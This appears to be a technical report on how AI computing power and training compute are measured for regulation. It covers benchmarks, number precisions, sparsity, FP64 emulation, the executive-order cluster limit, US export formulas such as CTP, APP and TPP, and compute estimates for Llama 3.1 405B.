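Reuters' *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026) reports that LineShine contains no advanced AI chips, probably because US export controls still cover the tools needed to make them. Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation said LineShine would not make the top five if the big cloud companies submitted their systems. Reuters also cites a 2025 study by Pilz, Sanders, Rahman and Heim, which found that xAI's Colossus was probably already more powerful than El Capitan.

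Low precision helps much less with sparse problems. Most scientific simulations are limited by memory bandwidth, according to *Scaling the memory wall using mixed-precision* (2025), which describes HPG-MxP, a sparse mixed-precision benchmark. Storing HPCG's values in 16 bits would only cut each non-zero entry from 12 bytes to 6, because the column number would stay the same size. The sparse product could therefore run at most about twice as fast, however quickly the chip multiplies.

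### One chip, many peak speeds

The theoretical peaks on a data sheet come from a simple multiplication. The H100 has 528 tensor cores, circuits that multiply small matrices. Each can perform 512 BF16 multiply-adds per clock cycle, and the clock runs at up to 1.83 billion cycles per second. Counting a multiply-add as two operations,

528 × 512 × 2 × 1.83 × 10^9 ≈ 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s

The table lists NVIDIA's published peak speeds for the H100 SXM, the fastest version of the H100, and rounded figures for the newer B200. All figures are in TFLOP/s except those in the INT8 row, which are in trillions of integer operations per second.

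| Format | H100, dense | H100, "with sparsity" | B200, dense |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP64, ordinary circuits | 34 | none | about 40 |
| FP64, tensor cores | 67 | none | about 40 |
| FP32, ordinary circuits | 67 | none | about 80 |
| TF32 | 495 | 989 | about 1,100 |
| BF16 and FP16 | 989 | 1,979 | about 2,250 |
| FP8 | 1,979 | 3,958 | about 4,500 |
| INT8 | 1,979 | 3,958 | about 4,500 |
| FP4 | not supported | not supported | about 9,000 |

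TF32 occupies 32 bits in memory but multiplies with only 19 of them: a sign bit, 8 exponent bits and 10 fraction bits. The largest jump in speed, a factor of seven on the H100, is from FP32 to TF32, because the work moves from ordinary circuits to tensor cores. Speed then doubles with each step to a smaller format. The B200's dense FP4 peak is about 225 times its FP64 peak.

The gap also appears in whole machines. Lux, a new American supercomputer with more than 4,000 AMD MI355X chips, has a peak of 317 PFLOP/s at FP64, 20,000 at FP8 and 40,000 at FP4, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026). Its HPL score is 220.79 PFLOP/s, according to The Vanguard USA's *ORNL's Lux Supercomputer Debuts at No. 14 on the Top500* (2026). That is 70 per cent of the FP64 peak and about half of one per cent of the FP4 peak.

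A computing speed is very hard to interpret if its precision isn't given. Global Times' *China's LineShine retains top supercomputer ranking in the world* (2026) quotes a Chinese official who put the country's "intelligent computing capacity" at 2,592 exaFLOP/s at the end of September, and adds that this figure and the TOP500's 64-bit speeds are measured differently. The figure equals about 2.6 million H100s at the chip's dense BF16 peak, 1.3 million at its FP8 peak, or nearly 39 million at its FP64 peak. The FP64 reading is implausible, since Epoch AI puts the world's total AI capacity at the equivalent of somewhat over 15 million H100s, according to Tom's Hardware. The BF16 and FP8 readings are both credible, and they differ by a factor of two.

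### Why "with sparsity" doubles the figure

Nvidia's chips support a pattern called 2:4 structured sparsity, in which at least two of every four neighbouring weights are zero. This is the sparsity listed on Nvidia's data sheets, and it has little to do with the sparse matrix in HPCG.

Suppose four weights are 0.9, 0, 0 and −0.4, and their inputs are 2, 5, 7 and 1. An ordinary dense calculation performs four multiplications and adds the products, which gives 1.8 + 0 + 0 − 0.4 = 1.4. With 2:4 sparsity, the chip stores only 0.9 and −0.4, plus two bits for each to record its position. It then selects the matching inputs, 2 and 1, and gets the same answer with two multiplications.

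When a chip skips the two multiplications by zero in a group of four, it can finish in up to half the time. Vendors still count all four when calculating speed, so the advertised figure doubles even though the circuits perform no more operations per second than before.

Structured sparsity is mainly useful for running a finished model, and developers rarely benefit from it in training. They normally have to force half the weights to zero, then train further to recover the lost accuracy. Weights also keep changing during training, and the backward pass uses the transposed weight matrix, where the zeros may not follow the required pattern.

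The doubled figure can still end up in an estimate of training compute. Suppose a developer trains a model in BF16 on 20,000 H100s for 90 days at 40 per cent of the dense peak. The training run uses 6.2 × 10^25 operations, which is below the 10^26 threshold in the American state laws. Someone who applies the same 40 per cent to the "with sparsity" figure on the H100 data sheet gets 1.2 × 10^26, which is above the threshold.

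### Emulated 64-bit arithmetic

Sparsity makes the credited operation count larger than the number of operations executed, while emulation can make it much smaller. As chip makers devote less silicon to FP64, programmers have found ways to build 64-bit results out of 8-bit operations. The best known is the Ozaki scheme.

It works like long multiplication. Someone who can multiply only two-digit numbers can still multiply 1,234 by 5,678 by splitting the first into 12 and 34 and the second into 56 and 78. The four small products are 12 × 56 = 672, 12 × 78 = 936, 34 × 56 = 1,904 and 34 × 78 = 2,652. Shifting each to its proper place and adding gives the exact product, 6,720,000 + 93,600 + 190,400 + 2,652 = 7,006,652.

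The Ozaki scheme splits whole matrices so that INT8 multiplications can produce an FP64 result. An FP64 fraction has 53 bits, counting the leading 1, and an INT8 number holds 7 bits and a sign, so the program cuts each matrix into eight slices. Multiplying every slice of one matrix by every slice of the other would take 64 INT8 matrix multiplications, but the program can skip 28 that affect only digits beyond FP64's accuracy, leaving 36. It sums each product in 32-bit integers, without rounding, then combines the results in 64-bit arithmetic. Matrices whose entries vary widely in size may need more slices.

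Multiplying two matrices of 10,000 × 10,000 numbers in this way gives three defensible totals:

| What the developer counts | Total |
|---|---|
| 64-bit results, as if the chip had FP64 circuits | 2 × 10^12 |
| Integer and floating-point operations executed | about 7.2 × 10^13 |
| Floating-point operations executed | less than 10^10 |

A literal reading of the American state laws gives the second total, 36 times the first. The EU's wording excludes the integer work, so only the final combining step counts. Neither the state laws nor the EU's wording specifies whether to count results or instructions.

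Dongarra and Luszczek note that emulating FP64 entirely on integer units is worthwhile only where 64-bit circuits are scarce. If each FP64 product takes 36 INT8 products, emulation is faster only on a chip whose INT8 speed is more than 36 times its FP64 speed. The H100's ratio is about 30, so its own FP64 circuits are faster. The B200's ratio is more than 100, so emulation could be up to about three times as fast as its FP64 circuits.

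A newer version of the scheme computes the product's remainders after division by several small numbers and reconstructs the full result from those remainders. It needs only about 15 INT8 products, so the executed count for the same product on the same chip changes again, from 36 times the number of results to about 15 times. *High-Performance and Power-Efficient Emulation of Matrix Multiplication using INT8 Matrix Engines* (Uchino, Ozaki and Imamura, 2025) reports that the emulation ran 1.4 times as fast as the native FP64 circuits of Nvidia's GH200 on large matrices.

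The TOP500's main ranking uses HPL. Dongarra and Luszczek contrast it with HPL-MxP and explain that HPL's rules require 64-bit arithmetic throughout. Taken literally, those rules exclude a run that does its multiplications in INT8. A supporter of emulating 64-bit arithmetic this way could reply that the answer is just as accurate and that the method produces no low-precision answer that needs correcting. The operation count for such a run would still be (2/3)n³ under HPL's formula, regardless of what the chips executed.

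AI developers have little reason to emulate FP64, because their models don't need that much precision. But they could emulate FP32 in the same way, since its 24-bit fraction fits into three BF16 numbers. Doing this for the parts of training that are more sensitive to precision would multiply the count of executed operations in those parts by up to nine.

### MLPerf Training, and which test is closest to AI training

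MLPerf Training measures only time, so it doesn't need to define what counts as an operation. MLCommons, an industry consortium, specifies a model, a dataset and a target quality, such as how well a language model predicts text it hasn't seen. Companies report how long their own hardware takes to train the model to that target. In the main division everyone must use the same model, but they can choose the chips, how many to use and, within limits, the precision. Training time varies by chance, so they repeat the run several times, drop the fastest and slowest and average the rest.

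Lower precision makes each step faster, but it may also make the model learn more slowly and so need more steps. Raw speed does not account for those extra steps, but they are included in the result when the model must reach a quality target.

An MLPerf result does not include the number of operations performed, and the training time alone is not enough to calculate it. If a company reports 10 minutes on 5,000 B200s, the chips could have performed at most 6.8 × 10^21 operations at the dense BF16 peak, or 2.7 × 10^22 at the FP4 peak. Two companies that train the same model to the same quality can also perform different numbers of operations. A larger cluster usually processes more examples at once, so the model tends to need more examples overall. The larger cluster may therefore perform more operations even if it finishes sooner.

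MLPerf is the closest of these tests to AI training because it runs actual training jobs, with their real mix of precisions, network traffic and delays. But it doesn't test training at large scale. Both totals in the example are below even the European Commission's 10^23 criterion, and a run of a few minutes doesn't show how much time a developer loses to hardware failures over several months.

HPL-MxP resembles training in its dense, low-precision matrix multiplication, and it has been run on machines that have no MLPerf results. But it factorises one enormous matrix, whereas training multiplies many smaller ones, and its 16-bit minimum excludes the FP8 arithmetic that many developers now use. A data-sheet peak is calculated without running a program, but it is still the usual starting point for estimating training compute from hardware. The estimate needs the dense peak at the precision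 the developer used and the share of that peak the run achieved.

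## Limits on the speed of clusters and chips

The choice of benchmark and precision matters most for rules that limit the speed of a machine. Executive Order 14110 set such a limit for whole clusters without specifying a number format. US export controls set limits for computers and chips, and since 1991 they have used three formulas to account for the length of the numbers.

### How many H100s make 10^20 operations per second

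The executive order, now revoked, required companies to report clusters with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. Dividing 10^20 by the peak speed of one chip gives the number of chips a company could install before it had to report. For an H100 at dense BF16, that is 10^20 ÷ (989 × 10^12), or about 101,000 chips. The table repeats the division for the other peak speeds on the data sheets.

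| Peak used | H100s needed | B200s needed |
|---|---|---|
| FP64, tensor cores | 1,490,000 | 2,500,000 |
| TF32, dense | 202,000 | 91,000 |
| BF16 or FP16, dense | 101,000 | 44,000 |
| FP8 or INT8, dense | 51,000 | 22,000 |
| FP8, "with sparsity" | 25,000 | 11,000 |
| FP4, dense | not supported | 11,000 |

The largest speed figure for the H100 is 59 times the smallest, and for the B200 it is 225 times. A company with 60,000 H100s would be under the limit of 10^20 operations per second at BF16, with 5.9 × 10^19, and over it at FP8, with 1.2 × 10^20. Reaching the limit takes fewer than half as many B200s as H100s at BF16, but a million more at FP64.

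The number of chips needed to reach the limit would be even higher at measured speeds. Eagle, a Microsoft cluster with about 14,400 H100s, scores 561 PFLOP/s on HPL, or 39 TFLOP/s per chip. At that rate, a cluster would need about 2.6 million H100s to reach 10^20 FLOP/s. If its HPCG score were 1 per cent of its HPL score, as on many large machines, it would need about 260 million H100s to reach the same speed on HPCG. That is far more than the world's stock of AI chips, so a limit stated in HPCG speed would not have applied to any cluster.

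### Which real machines would have exceeded the limit

The largest cluster known in March 2025 was xAI's Colossus. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) lists 200,000 chips there, probably 150,000 H100s and 50,000 H200s, and estimates its speed at 2.0 × 10^20 FLOP/s at 16 bits. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100, so the FP64 peak of Colossus is about 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP/s. Its speed was therefore twice the limit at 16 bits, but only about an eighth of the limit at 64 bits.

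The next table gives theoretical peak speeds in exaFLOP/s. The limit is 100 exaFLOP/s. The FP64 peaks of El Capitan, Eagle and LineShine come from TOP500 (2026). Where only one low-precision figure is available, the others are estimated by assuming that halving the bits doubles the speed.

| Machine | FP64 | 16-bit, dense | 8-bit, dense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus | 13 | 200 | 400 |
| El Capitan | 2.8 | 44 | 88 |
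| Eagle | 0.85 | 14 | 29 |
| Lux | 0.32 | 10 | 20 |
| LineShine | 2.7 | 7.9 (measured on HPL-MxP) | no figure |

LineShine, first on the TOP500, is far below the limit of 10^20 FLOP/s on every available figure. Its FP64 peak is about 1/37 of the limit and its HPL-MxP score about 1/13. Even if its 16-bit peak were four times its FP64 peak, it would be only 11 exaFLOP/s, against a limit of 100. Whether El Capitan is over the limit depends on which 8-bit peak is counted, since its dense peak is just under the limit and the figure "with sparsity" would be well over it.

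Machines with similar HPL scores can also differ widely in peak speed at low precision. Pilz and colleagues compare Eagle with Fugaku, which has no chips built for low-precision work. Eagle's HPL score is about 1.3 times Fugaku's, but its 8-bit peak is nearly seven times as high.

According to Harned, California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, used the order's speed and network figures but did not require the cluster to be in a single data centre. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) cites the same speed, 10^20 operations per second, as a typical figure for cluster limits. It does not specify a numerical precision either.

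### What "theoretical maximum" settles

The rule doesn't depend on a benchmark because it uses a cluster's "theoretical maximum" speed. An owner can't claim that a cluster is slower because of a poor network or inefficient software. At 40 per cent utilisation, Colossus would perform about 8 × 10^19 BF16 operations per second, which is below the limit, but the order's limit applied to the chips' maximum speed. This also makes the rule easy to apply, because an owner needs only a chip count and a data sheet.

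The order didn't specify a numerical precision. "Maximum" suggests the fastest format the chips support, which on a B200 is FP4. But the order also referred to capacity "for training AI", which suggests a format that developers actually train in. A company could have defended BF16 or FP8 on that basis, and their speeds differ by a factor of two. The order also didn't say whether to include the doubling of speed from structured sparsity.

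Even at one precision, calculations of a cluster's peak speed can differ. TOP500 lists Eagle's FP64 peak as 847 PFLOP/s, but its 14,400 H100s would total 965 PFLOP/s at the data-sheet figure of 67 TFLOP/s each, which is 14 per cent higher. The difference probably comes from clock speed. Nvidia calculates its peak at the highest clock the chip can reach, while TOP500 uses an advertised clock rate and notes that turbo clocks can be higher.

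Legislators can avoid most of this problem by naming the precision, as the US export rules have done since October 2022. The rules define a supercomputer as a system with a theoretical capacity of at least 100 PFLOP/s at 64 bits, or 200 PFLOP/s at 32 bits, in a space of no more than 41,600 cubic feet. About 1,500 H100s reach the 64-bit figure. Reaching it with B200s takes 2,500 chips, which together have nearly four times the BF16 speed of the 1,500 H100s. The definition is clear, but it becomes looser for AI clusters as chip makers devote less silicon to 64-bit arithmetic.

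### Two older export formulas

Export officials have tried to reduce a computer to one number for 35 years. The first of the three formulas, Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP), applied from August 1991 to April 2006. It gave each processor a theoretical performance,

TP = R × (1/3 + WL ÷ 96)

where R is the calculating rate in millions of operations per second and WL is the word length in bits. The bracket equals 1 for 64 bits, 1/2 for 16 bits and 5/12 for 8 bits, so shorter numbers earned less credit, though still a good deal. For a computer with several processors, the formula added their performances with a discount:

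CTP = TP₁ + C₂ × TP₂ + … + Cₙ × TPₙ

The coefficient C was 0.75 for processors that shared memory and lower for those connected more loosely. Two processors of 1,000 units each that shared memory therefore had a CTP of 1,750.

*A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006), from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, gives two reasons for dropping CTP. CTP greatly overrated systems built from ordinary processors compared with vector supercomputers, which apply one instruction to a long list of numbers and were more useful for the work that worried the government. It had also become difficult to calculate, sometimes requiring confidential design details, and even then experts disagreed about the answer.

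The United States and Japan proposed a replacement in 2005, and the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international export control group, accepted it unanimously. The US adopted Adjusted Peak Performance (APP) on 24 April 2006:

APP = W₁ × R₁ + W₂ × R₂ + … + Wₙ × Rₙ

In the APP formula, R is the processor's peak rate of additions and multiplications on numbers of 64 bits or more, in TFLOP/s. W is 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for all others. The Bureau of Industry and Security based the 0.9 on the share of peak speed that vector machines had reached on the applications it cared about. APP can therefore be calculated without benchmarking the individual computer, although its weights are based on past measurements.

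Two of the Bureau's examples use processor cores that run at 2.6 billion cycles per second and perform two operations per cycle, or 0.0052 TFLOP/s per core. The Cray XT3 links its processors through a proprietary network, so exporters count all of them, and 4,096 processors have an APP of 0.3 × 0.0052 × 4,096 = 6.39. The other example is a cluster of four-core servers joined by Ethernet. Exporters count only one server, so the cluster's APP is 0.00624 however many servers it has. With 1,024 servers, it would have as many cores as the Cray but about a thousandth of the APP.

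This treatment also applies to InfiniBand, the network that connects Eagle, so under the 2006 guidance Eagle would have the rating of a single server. The executive order instead counted every machine in a data centre connected by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second.

APP also gives a rating of zero to chips without 64-bit arithmetic, such as Google's TPUs. This made sense for simulations of weapons or weather, but it makes the measure useless for AI chips. APP still applies to general-purpose computers, and AMD (2026) issued export compliance metrics for its EPYC server processors in April.

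### Total processing performance

For AI chips, the US added a different measure in October 2022. It multiplied a chip's speed by the bit length of the operation and controlled chips that scored 4,800 or more, provided they could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia responded by selling China the A800 and H800, versions of its A100 and H100 with slower links. A year later, Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the condition about links and named the measure total processing performance (TPP):

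TPP = 2 × multiply-adds per second, in trillions × bit length

The TFLOP/s figures on data sheets already include the factor of 2, so TPP equals the advertised TFLOP/s multiplied by the number of bits. The rule also resolves questions that the executive order left open. Exporters use the chip's theoretical peak for dense matrices, without the sparsity doubling, and take the highest result across number formats.

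A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needs a licence for export to China. A chip with a TPP of 1,600 or more also needs one if its performance density, which is TPP divided by its silicon area in square millimetres, is at least 5.92. The density test stops a buyer from assembling the same computing power out of many small chips. A second tier applies to some slower data-centre chips.

The next table compares how much one operation counts under each rule, with a 64-bit operation set at 1. It leaves out APP's processor weights.

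| Rule | 64-bit | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTP, 1991 to 2006 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.375 |
| APP, since 2006 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Speed × bit length, since 2022 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.0625 |
| Executive order's cluster limit, 2023 to 2025 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Speed usually doubles when the bit length halves, and weighting by bit length cancels this out. The H100 has a TPP of 989 × 16 = 15,824 at BF16 and 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 at FP8, which are the same apart from rounding. Its FP64 rating of 67 × 64 = 4,288 is below the main threshold, but the threshold applies to the chip's highest rating.

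Multiplying speed by bit length cancels out the effect of precision only where halving the bit length doubles the speed. This holds for the B200, which scores 36,000 at 16, 8 and 4 bits. It also holds for Lux at 8 and 4 bits, since 20 exaFLOP/s × 8 and 40 exaFLOP/s × 4 both equal 160. But AMD's MI355X, the chip in Lux, also supports a 6-bit format at the same speed as its 4-bit one, which raises the result to 40 × 6 = 240, or 50% higher.

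Nvidia's B300, a later Blackwell chip, breaks the pattern at 4 bits. It runs dense FP4 at about 15,000 TFLOP/s and FP8 at about 5,000, which gives a TPP of about 60,000 at FP4 and 40,000 at FP8. Its rating under the rule is the higher of the two figures, although the extra FP4 speed mainly helps to run finished models. TPP is still far steadier than an unweighted count, because it rises by half between FP8 and FP4 while raw speed triples.

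### Limits on memory bandwidth

TPP does not measure how fast a chip can fetch data, and the H20, which Nvidia made for China, showed how much this matters. It performs about 148 TFLOP/s at 16 bits, so its TPP is about 2,370, well under the 4,800 threshold. Yet Pilz and colleagues note that it matches the H100 at running models on certain workloads, with a seventh of the raw computing power.

The roofline formula shows how the H20 can generate tokens faster than the H100 despite having far less arithmetic power. To produce one token, a chip reads each weight the model uses and performs two operations with it. At 8 bits, a weight takes up one byte, so the arithmetic intensity is 2 FLOP per byte for one user. If the chip serves 30 users at once, it can use each weight 30 times per reading, which raises the intensity to 60. The H20's memory delivers 4.0 terabytes per second and the H100's 3.35,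 so at this intensity memory limits the H20 to 240 TFLOP/s and the H100 to 201. Training has a much higher intensity, so the H100 is faster there.

In April 2025 Nvidia disclosed that the US government had begun to require a licence for the H20 and for any chip that matched its memory or interconnect bandwidth. The Bureau of Industry and Security published a limit in January 2026. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) offers case-by-case review for exports to China and Macau if a chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Applications for other chips face a presumption of denial. The rule changes how officials judge applications but not the TPP threshold of 4,800 for needing a licence.

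| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth, GB/s | Below both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,800 | 3,350 | Yes |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | about 8,000 | No |

The Bureau gives the H200 and the MI325X as examples of chips that qualify, and the TPP limit is barely above the MI325X. None of the four chips exceeds only the bandwidth limit, so for now that limit mostly guards against a future chip with modest arithmetic speed and very fast memory, in effect an improved H20.

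Bandwidth here means the total traffic between the chip and all its memory, whether or not that memory is in the same package. This includes memory that the chip reaches through its external connections, unless the exporter has already counted it in the chip's interconnect bandwidth, so every connection counts toward at least one of the two totals.

An independent American laboratory must confirm, usually by testing a sample, that each shipment's TPP, memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth and memory capacity do not exceed the figures in the application. The total TPP of a product exported to China and Macau may not exceed half the total TPP of that product shipped to customers in the United States.

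The Bureau conceded that operations per second do not fully describe a chip when it added a second number. Al Ramiah and colleagues agree, but for clusters they consider memory and interconnect measures too complex and variable to serve as a trigger, and would keep them for secondary checks. This objection is weaker for a single chip, whose bandwidth is a fixed figure on the data sheet, than for a cluster, whose bandwidth depends on how the owner connects thousands of machines.

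### How researchers count AI clusters

Enforcing a limit on cluster speed depends on knowing which clusters exist. Pilz and colleagues compiled a list of about 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to early 2025, using automated searches, company announcements, the TOP500 and existing data on AI models. They included any system that began operating with at least 1 per cent of the speed of the fastest system at the time, and counted all chips on one campus as a single system.

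The researchers calculate speed by multiplying the number of chips by each chip's advertised peak without sparsity, normally at 16 bits. They chose 16 bits because 92 per cent of the systems they analysed support it. Using the fastest format would have made machines from the early 2020s look more powerful than they were, since few developers trained at 8 bits then. But a 16-bit count misses the speed companies have since gained by moving to 8 bits. Developers rarely report which precision they train in, so the researchers could not correct for this in each system.

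The choice of precision affects comparisons between countries. Pilz and colleagues put American systems at a total of 9.1 × 10^20 FLOP/s and Chinese ones at 1.9 × 10^20, a ratio of 4.8. They also convert each system to "H100-equivalents" by dividing its speed at the lowest precision its chips support, down to 8 bits, by the H100's 8-bit speed. On that basis, the United States has 850,000 and China has 110,000, a ratio of 7.7. The FLOP/s totals are consistent with peak speeds at 16 bits, so the second ratio is probably higher because a larger share of Chinese chips gain little or no speed at 8 bits.

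The list covers only 10 to 20 per cent of the capacity that meets its definition, an estimate the researchers checked against chip production and company holdings. Coverage varies by company, from about 43 per cent of Meta's chips to less than 4 per cent of Google's TPUs and none of Apple's chips. About half of the 25 largest known training runs have a matching system on the list. The list is good enough for studying trends, but a regulator who used it to find every cluster above 10^20 would miss many.

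According to ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026), the research organisation Epoch AI was tracking 96 of the largest sites in November 2026, and the two biggest, Colossus 2 and Stargate Abilene, together had the equivalent of 2.1 million H100s. At the H100's BF16 peak, that is about 21 times the old limit. ITPro puts the tracked sites' total at 15.8 million H100-equivalents, but Tom's Hardware gives a similar number for all the AI computing capacity in the world. Both can be right only if the 96 sites hold nearly all of that capacity, so one outlet has probably misread Epoch's figure.

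### Why the TOP500 misses most of them

Participation in the TOP500 is voluntary, and a company with a large AI cluster has little reason to take part. Pilz and colleagues point out that an HPL run takes the machine and its engineers away from profitable work. It also reveals the size of the cluster to competitors, and the score is a poor guide to training performance.

Some public laboratories also do not submit results, even if they run the test. The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* (2025) names the Chinese national laboratories and the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. China stopped submitting its fastest machines around 2021, after the US had put several Chinese supercomputing organisations on a trade blacklist, according to Tom's Hardware's *China tops the TOP500 with a CPU-only supercomputer*. Pilz and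 colleagues say Chinese submissions ended in 2022. The Chinese system LineShine, entered in June 2026, was an exception, and TOP500 (2026) reported no other large Chinese system in November.

The 500 machines on the November list reached a combined 19.57 exaFLOP/s on HPL, according to Tom's Hardware. At Eagle's 39 TFLOP/s per chip, about 500,000 H100s would match that total. Colossus, with 200,000 chips, would score 7.8 exaFLOP/s at the same rate, or 3.5 times LineShine's result. Its larger network would probably reduce that speed somewhat.

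## Counting the operations in a training run

Developers estimate the total operations in a training run, either from the model's structure and data or from the chips used and the training time, because no standard tool counts them accurately. Sevilla, Ho and Besiroglu (2023), in *Please Report Your Compute*, found that profilers, which measure what a chip does as it runs, sometimes count too many operations or too few. Careful estimates for the same run are usually within a factor of two of each other, but mistakes can produce much larger differences. Calculations for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model, can range from 3.3 × 10^24 to 6 × 10^25 FLOP, which puts them on either side of the EU's threshold.

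### Six operations per parameter per token

The architecture-based method relies on the fact that each parameter takes part in about six operations for every token in training. Take one weight w, which connects an input x to an output y:

1. In the forward pass, the chip multiplies w by x and adds the product to a running sum for y. That takes two operations.
2. The backward pass starts from the model's error and works back towards the input. It gives y a number g, which measures how much the error would change if y changed slightly. The chip multiplies w by g and adds the product to a running sum for x, so that earlier layers can do the same. That takes two more.
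3. The chip also multiplies x by g to find how the error depends on w, and adds the result to a total for all the tokens in the batch. That takes another two.

The program then adjusts each weight once per batch. A batch can hold millions of tokens, so this step adds almost nothing to the cost per token. A forward pass therefore costs about 2 FLOP per parameter per token and a backward pass about 4. For a model with P parameters and D training tokens,

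C ≈ 6 × P × D

For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the forward pass takes about 34 million operations per token, and the backward pass adds about 67 million. Training a model with 100 billion parameters reaches the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations after about 16.7 trillion tokens.

D includes repeated passes over the same data. In one of the European Commission's worked examples, a developer trained a model with 2.6 billion parameters on the same 61 billion tokens 164 times. That makes about 10 trillion tokens and 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP, which is above the Commission's criterion for general-purpose models. Counting each token only once would give a total 164 times too small.

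### What the formula leaves out

Some parameters are not used in arithmetic. A language model looks up each token in an embedding table, which stores a list of numbers for every token in its vocabulary. *Estimation*, Epoch AI's guide to its model database, counts this lookup as zero FLOP. Embedding tables held about 62 million of the 213 million parameters in the original 2017 transformer, the design behind today's language models, but they hold a tiny share of the parameters in the largest models.

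Developers sometimes freeze part of a model, for example when they add image recognition to a finished language model. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, counts 4 FLOP per token for each frozen parameter instead of 6, because the chip skips step 3. If all the frozen layers come before the trainable ones, the chip can also skip step 2 for them, which leaves 2 FLOP per token.

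The biggest omission is usually attention, the part of the model that lets each token draw on earlier ones. For every token, the chip compares a list of numbers with the lists for all the earlier tokens, then combines information from them according to how well they match. These steps multiply numbers from different tokens together and involve no parameters, so 6PD does not include them. Over a forward and a backward pass, they cost on average about

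6 × layers × width × T

operations per token, where width is the length of the list that represents each token and T is the length of the text in tokens. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers and a width of 16,384. For this model, attention adds about 4 per cent to 6PD on texts of 8,192 tokens but 67 per cent on texts of 131,072. It doubles the total at about 197,000 tokens, or 12 times the width.

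*FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP*, a practical guide on a personal blog, therefore recommends 6PD only for texts shorter than 12 times the model's width. The Commission's guidelines contain a similar condition but compare the wrong quantity. They accept the formula for "large" models, which a footnote defines as those whose number of parameters is well over one twelfth of the number of tokens in the context. The footnote probably should refer to width instead of the number of parameters. As written, a model that reads texts of 131,072 tokens qualifies if it has well over 11,000 parameters, so the condition excludes no real language model.

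### Working from chips and hours

The hardware-based method needs no information about the model:

C = N × L × H × U

The number of operations in a training run is N × L × H × U, where N is the number of chips, L is the time in seconds, H is each chip's theoretical peak in FLOP/s and U is the utilisation, the share of that peak the run achieved. If the number of chips changes during the run, the developer calculates each period separately and adds the results. Epoch AI gives the example of ImageGPT, an image model that took about 2,500 chip-days to train on Nvidia V100s. At a peak of 125 TFLOP/s and an assumed utilisation of 30 per cent, the total is 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

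Utilisation is the hardest of the four to establish. Epoch AI puts it at 30 to 50 per cent for large training runs, and Erben and colleagues at 20 to 60 per cent. Chips lose the rest of their peak speed mostly while waiting for data from memory or other chips. But engineers use the word "utilisation" for at least three different quantities.

- **Model FLOP utilisation (MFU)** is the number of operations the model's training mathematically requires per second, divided by the theoretical peak.
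- **Hardware FLOP utilisation (HFU)** also includes operations that the chips repeat. The backward pass needs intermediate results, called activations, from the forward pass. Storing them all takes a lot of memory, so many developers discard some and compute them again. Recomputing everything adds a second forward pass, which raises the cost from 6 to 8 FLOP per parameter per token.
- **"GPU utilisation"** in monitoring tools is the share of time in which a GPU (graphics processing unit, the usual type of AI chip) was running any program at all. It can read almost 100 per cent while most of the chip's arithmetic circuits are idle.

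The next table applies all three to a training run that mathematically requires 8 × 10^24 FLOP. The run has an MFU of 40 per cent and recomputes all its activations.

| Value used for U | Utilisation | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| MFU | 40% | 8.0 × 10^24 |
| HFU | 53% | 1.07 × 10^25 |
| Monitored GPU utilisation | 99% | 1.98 × 10^25 |

Only the MFU figure leaves the run below the EU's threshold. The Commission's guidelines define U as the "average percentage of GPU utilisation", which literally means the reading on the monitoring tool. The Commission can't have meant that, because multiplying a chip's peak speed by the share of time it was busy doesn't give the number of operations it performed. The Commission's examples also use 50 per cent, which is typical for MFU but very low for a monitoring tool. Erben and colleagues, whose study was part of the expert work behind the guidelines,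 define U as the share of theoretical peak that the run achieved.

Providers must still choose between MFU and HFU. Under the guidelines, they need not count recomputed activations, so MFU is the better choice. A provider that uses HFU will report up to a third more than it has to. A literal reading of the American state laws favours HFU, because the chips perform the repeated operations.

### Llama 3.1 405B, both ways

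Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives a training budget of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for Llama 3.1 405B. The model is dense, which means that it uses all 405 billion parameters for every token. The budget corresponds to about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × 405 × 10^9 × 15.6 × 10^12 ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

A more detailed calculation cited by Erben and colleagues gives 4.06 × 10^25 operations, about 7 per cent more than 3.79 × 10^25. Attention can account for the whole difference. According to their study, about 95 per cent of the training used texts of around 8,000 tokens, where attention adds 4 per cent, and 5 per cent used texts of around 131,000 tokens, where it adds 67 per cent. The weighted average increase is 7.3 per cent, which brings the total to 4.07 × 10^25.

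For the hardware-based method, Meta reports that each H100 sustained 380 to 430 TFLOP/s, an MFU of 38 to 43 per cent at BF16. Meta's model card lists 30.84 million H100-hours. With an MFU of 41 per cent, Meta's figure for 16,384 chips on texts of 8,192 tokens, the total is

30.84 × 10^6 × 3,600 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.41 ≈ 4.5 × 10^25

This is 11 per cent above the detailed count. The full range of MFU values gives 4.2 to 4.7 × 10^25. The reported hours may include time the chips spent restarting or doing other work, which would not lower the MFU of the training steps. Hardware failures probably account for only a small part of this time, since Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that such failures reduced utilisation by about 1 per cent.

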